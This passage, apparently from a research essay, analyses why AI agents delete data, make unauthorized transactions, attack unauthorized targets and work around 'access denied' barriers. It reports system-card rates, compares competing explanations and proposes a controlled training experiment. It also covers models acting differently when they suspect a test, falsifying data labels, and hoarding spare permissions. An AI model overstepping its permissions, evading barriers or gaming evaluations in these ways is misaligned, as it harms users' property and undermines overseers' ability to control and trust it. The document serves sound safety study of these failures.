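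Deleted data is only a small part of the problem in tests like these. In OpenAI's workplace tests in the Astra system card, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, made unauthorized transactions in 38.0%, and leaked data in 14.1%. Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of cases and leaked data in 4.3%. A payment or a leaked document can be as hard to take back as a deleted file, but in a simulated shop or mailbox, a reset undoes all three.

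The best-known new result is about whether models stay within an authorized target. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult or impossible security exercises and placed a second, easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. OpenAI reports that Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. The system card lists a rate of 55.4% for Sol at the highest reasoning setting, again compared with 0% for Astra. Astra solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately.

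Astra did less well at respecting ordinary obstacles. In another test, the agent ran into a barrier during office work, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts, and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but an agent that tries to get around a refusal could do the same when the stakes are higher.

### Four explanations and their predictions

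The table compares four explanations for these accidents by where each predicts damage and what each predicts would reduce it.

| Explanation | When damage should be most common | What should reduce it most |
|---|---|---|
| Resets made damage cheap | When the loss falls on others or comes after the task, even if the agent knows it is permanent | Penalizing damage in training |
| The agent didn't know the action was destructive | When the effect of a command is hard to see | Showing the agent what a command will delete |
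| Training rewarded autonomy over asking | When instructions are unclear and a question would hold up the work | Rewarding useful questions |
| The agent took a real system for a test | When the surroundings look artificial | Giving the agent good evidence that the system is real |

Ignorance fits the HOME deletions well but the virtual machine deletions less well, since Sol meant to delete machines and was wrong only about which ones it was allowed to delete. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, Sol's written reasoning in OpenAI's tests of destructive actions described planned deletions of existing work more explicitly than GPT-5.5's did. So in many of those cases the agent knew it was deleting something, though it may not have known that the owner had no other copy.

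The preference for autonomy is closest to OpenAI's diagnosis. OpenAI attributes misaligned coding behavior mostly to overeagerness to finish the task and to treating actions as permitted unless they are clearly prohibited. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning settings caused part of the increase in this behavior over GPT-5.5, and found that instructions to be persistent made the problem worse.

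This explanation also accounts for the change between models. Resets alone can't explain why severe flags rose with Sol and fell with Astra, because GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra probably all trained largely in disposable sandboxes. Resets could still explain why a more persistent agent was also more destructive, since nothing in such a sandbox penalizes persistence.

Sol still asked for confirmation when it had a rule to follow. OpenAI reports that when it gave its models a policy listing the actions that require confirmation, Sol scored 0.93 for following the policy in general cases and GPT-5.5 scored 0.94. The accidents may therefore come mainly from situations that no rule covered.

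The effects of resets and autonomy are hard to separate because both favor guessing over asking. In the virtual machine example, the agent can't find the machines the user named, so it must guess or ask. With invented numbers, completing the task earns 1 point. If a user is there to answer, asking always leads to success but loses 0.05 points for the delay. If no user is there, asking ends the attempt with a score of 0. A wrong guess fails the task and destroys work worth 5 points, which lowers the score only if training counts damage. The table lists the higher average score, followed by the choice that earns it.

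| Training conditions | Guess is right 80% of the time | Guess is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No user, damage ignored | Guess (0.80 against 0) | Guess (0.97 against 0) |
| User answers, damage ignored | Ask (0.95 against 0.80) | Guess (0.97 against 0.95) |
| No user, damage counted | Ask (0 against −0.20) | Guess (0.82 against 0) |
| User answers, damage counted | Ask (0.95 against −0.20) | Ask (0.95 against 0.82) |

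An agent that is often wrong learns to ask if designers make either change, but one that is nearly always right learns to ask only if they make both. Designers who fix only one of these problems should expect the remaining accidents to persist as agents get better at guessing.

### When an agent takes a real system for a test

An agent that believes it is in a sandbox may think its actions cannot cause harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

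Resets may contribute to this kind of error, because an agent trained only in disposable environments has good reason to expect that the next one is disposable too, especially if its instructions say so. But a mistaken belief does little to justify a destructive action unless the agent is extremely confident in it. If a shortcut gains 1 point and would cause 100 points of damage in a real system, an agent that takes the damage into account should use the shortcut only when it is at least 99% sure that the system is a simulation. At 95%, the expected damage is 5 points.

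An agent that takes a destructive action when it is only 95% sure it is in a test is giving the damage too little weight, even if its estimate is right. An agent that cares about the damage has good reason to look for evidence first, for instance by checking whether a website existed before the test began. Skipping such a check is therefore a useful sign that the agent has learned to ignore damage, since it would then gain nothing from checking.

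The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a related experiment on Astra, and OpenAI published the findings. Astra worked on difficult simulated security exercises in which somebody appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 attempts.

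Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly concluded that it was, for sound reasons. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this influenced its behavior. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the experiment is much weaker evidence about real systems. But the simulation was presumably about as convincing under both sets of instructions, so the drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests that unclear permission mattered a great deal. This fits OpenAI's point that agents treat whatever isn't prohibited as allowed.

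An agent that believes it is being tested can also behave better, if it expects somebody to grade its conduct. Tests for destructive behavior can therefore make an agent look more reckless than it is, because it knows the files are fake, or more careful, because it expects to be graded.

### From incentive to habit

Even if resets make damage inconsequential in training, agents won't necessarily treat it that way elsewhere. Reinforcement learning starts with a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many accounts of people regretting that they had no backup. The model may have learned a good deal of caution from that writing, which resets don't remove.

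A simple calculation shows when such caution should last. Some training methods subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, equal to a weight β times a standard measure of the difference between the two. For a choice between a careless action and a careful one, the best policy under that penalty satisfies

odds of being careless after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the extra average score that carelessness earns. If Δ is zero, as when a reset only makes the score indifferent to damage, the odds stay where they were and the original caution survives.

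Training makes a model less cautious when the careless route scores higher. In the data-folder example, deletion scored 0.9 on average and careful repair 0.6, so Δ is 0.3. If the original model deletes the folder 1% of the time, the best policy deletes it 17% of the time when β is 0.1 and 80% of the time when β is 0.05. The same difference in score can therefore lead to deletion occasionally or most of the time, depending on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

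Without such a penalty, the model's original caution still offers some protection. If a model is careless in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no carelessness for training to reinforce. But across 10,000 tasks with eight attempts each, the model would make about 800 careless attempts, which may be enough to establish the habit if most of them score well.

Whether a habit then carries over to a user's computer depends on how similar the two situations look to the model. The commands are often identical, and an agent can follow a routine such as deleting temporary folders at the end of a task without having any view about other people's property. The command-line study by Tian and colleagues, in which a model printed more binary files after training on test results alone, suggests that habits can grow as a side effect of training. But a laptop full of family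 photographs differs from a container in ways a language model can easily recognize, and the model may draw on what people say about losing such photographs.

Astra's results offer some evidence that learned restraint can carry over to new tasks. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments around the unauthorized second target. Astra's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and Astra left this target alone. OpenAI created the test with "access denied" messages after Astra's training had finished, and Astra also tried to get around that restriction far less often than Sol. If restraint can spread this way, carelessness could also spread from tasks where it wasn't penalized.

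A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra may have behaved well because it recognized the tests. Astra's written reasoning considered how somebody would grade it in about half of the exercises with the second target. That awareness appeared to shape its behavior in only 3.4% of the attempts where it behaved well. The post replies that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models had, so it could leave such thoughts out. To address that objection, researchers could compare the agent's behavior on tests it recognizes with its behavior during real use, since reading more of the reasoning can't settle it.

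The post also points out that the largest improvements came in situations resembling the Hugging Face incident, as one would expect if OpenAI had fixed particular symptoms but not the underlying habit. This is a serious point, but the post understates the improvement elsewhere. It says less severe flags in the replayed coding sessions were about equally common for both models, but OpenAI reports them in 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra. It also gives one of Sol's results from the testing company Apollo Research as 0.36% instead of 36%.

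A result from Apollo's simulated research task, which concerned the welfare of AI models, bears on whether a model can respond to consequences that its reward never covered. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained how inaccurate data could harm the models concerned, and Astra falsified no labels, compared with about 34 cases expected at the ordinary rate. The description of harm to others therefore changed what Astra did, although the harm came after the task and nobody in the test was scoring it.

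Apollo considers the low rates of misbehavior weak evidence about Astra's alignment. It found signs that the model knew it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. The model may also have taken the explanation of the harm as a hint about what the examiners wanted.

An agent's concern for consequences beyond its task isn't always reassuring. Carlsmith describes a model that wants gold coins for all time, so it cares about outcomes later than those its training rewarded. The same might be true of an agent that wants its project to succeed next month. Such an agent has a reason to keep backups, but also to keep the administrator's password.

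### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of the deployed cases can isolate the effect of resets, because companies change many parts of training between models. Researchers could isolate it by training copies of a single model on the same tasks, with the same tools and turn limits. Each copy would work through a long series of office and coding jobs in a workspace that also holds other people's files. Some later jobs would need files the agent had made earlier, but none would need a colleague's files.

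The experiment would vary three things independently:

1. **Reset interval.** The workspace returns to its original state after every job or after every 20.
2. **Credit horizon.** An action earns credit from the current job alone or from the next 19 as well.
3. **Damage scoring.** A program either ignores lost files or subtracts a penalty for each one that the user hadn't asked the agent to delete.

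Frequent resets are difficult to combine with a long credit horizon because each reset removes the damage before later jobs begin. Researchers can solve this by copying the workspace at the end of each job. The agent then starts its next training job in a restored workspace, while a second copy of the agent carries out the following 19 jobs in the damaged one. Those results count toward the first agent's score, although it never observes them. This method requires many extra jobs, but it separates the agent's experience of resets from the consequences that determine its score.

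With two settings for each factor there are eight conditions. The arithmetic from earlier sections makes a prediction for each change on its own:

| Change | Care with its own files | Care with other people's files | Gathering spare permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer resets only | No change | No change | No change |
| Longer credit horizon only | More | No change | More |
| Damage scoring only | More | More | No change |

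The prediction in the first row would be the most informative if it turned out to be wrong. Agents that live with old damage might become more careful even though their score doesn't reward care, which would mean they learn something from lasting damage that the reward calculation leaves out. If rarer resets had no effect but scoring damage had a large one, designers could keep disposable sandboxes and concentrate on what they measure before wiping them.

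The researchers would then test every copy of the agent on systems it had never seen in training, such as a mailbox, a cloud account and a laptop with a different operating system. These systems would also be disposable, but their contents would be realistic. Nothing the agent did there would affect its training.

Each test of reversibility caution would have two versions, one with a backup and one without. A cautious agent deletes the file when it has found a backup and otherwise looks for another way to do the job. An agent that rarely deletes anything in either version is timid rather than cautious. Tests of resource hoarding would include permissions that the current job doesn't need, and would count how many the agent takes and how many it still holds at the end. A version in which the job does need the permission would show whether an agent that takes few of them is restrained or has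 failed to notice that they are available.

A few additions would test the rival explanations. Researchers could ask each copy, in a separate session, what a command would delete, which would identify the accidents caused by ignorance. They could provide a simulated user in half of the trials and see whether the agent asks. They could also vary the strength of the evidence that a system is live. If damage falls sharply when that evidence is strong, many of the accidents in the other trials probably happened because the agent mistook the system for a test.

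The tests would have to tempt the agent fairly often, because lower rates of destructive action take more trials to compare. Researchers need about 750 trials in each group to tell a deletion rate of 3% from one of 6% at the usual standards of statistical confidence. They would need about 30,000 to tell apart rates as low as those of the severe flags for Sol and Astra in OpenAI's replayed sessions. Extra trials can't replace extra training runs, because two copies trained in the same way can still develop different habits by chance. Five runs per condition would mean training 40 copies, which is feasible with a small model, though a small model may learn less caution from its training text than a large one.

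The researchers should also test the original model before this training begins, to measure how much each copy's caution changes. They should then repeat the experiment with tasks in which the careful route is as quick and reliable as the destructive one, so that damage brings neither a penalty nor extra reward. If agents still become careless, resets are more dangerous than the formula above implies. If they become careless only when destruction saves time, designers could protect much of a model's original caution by ensuring that careful solutions score at least as well as destructive ones.
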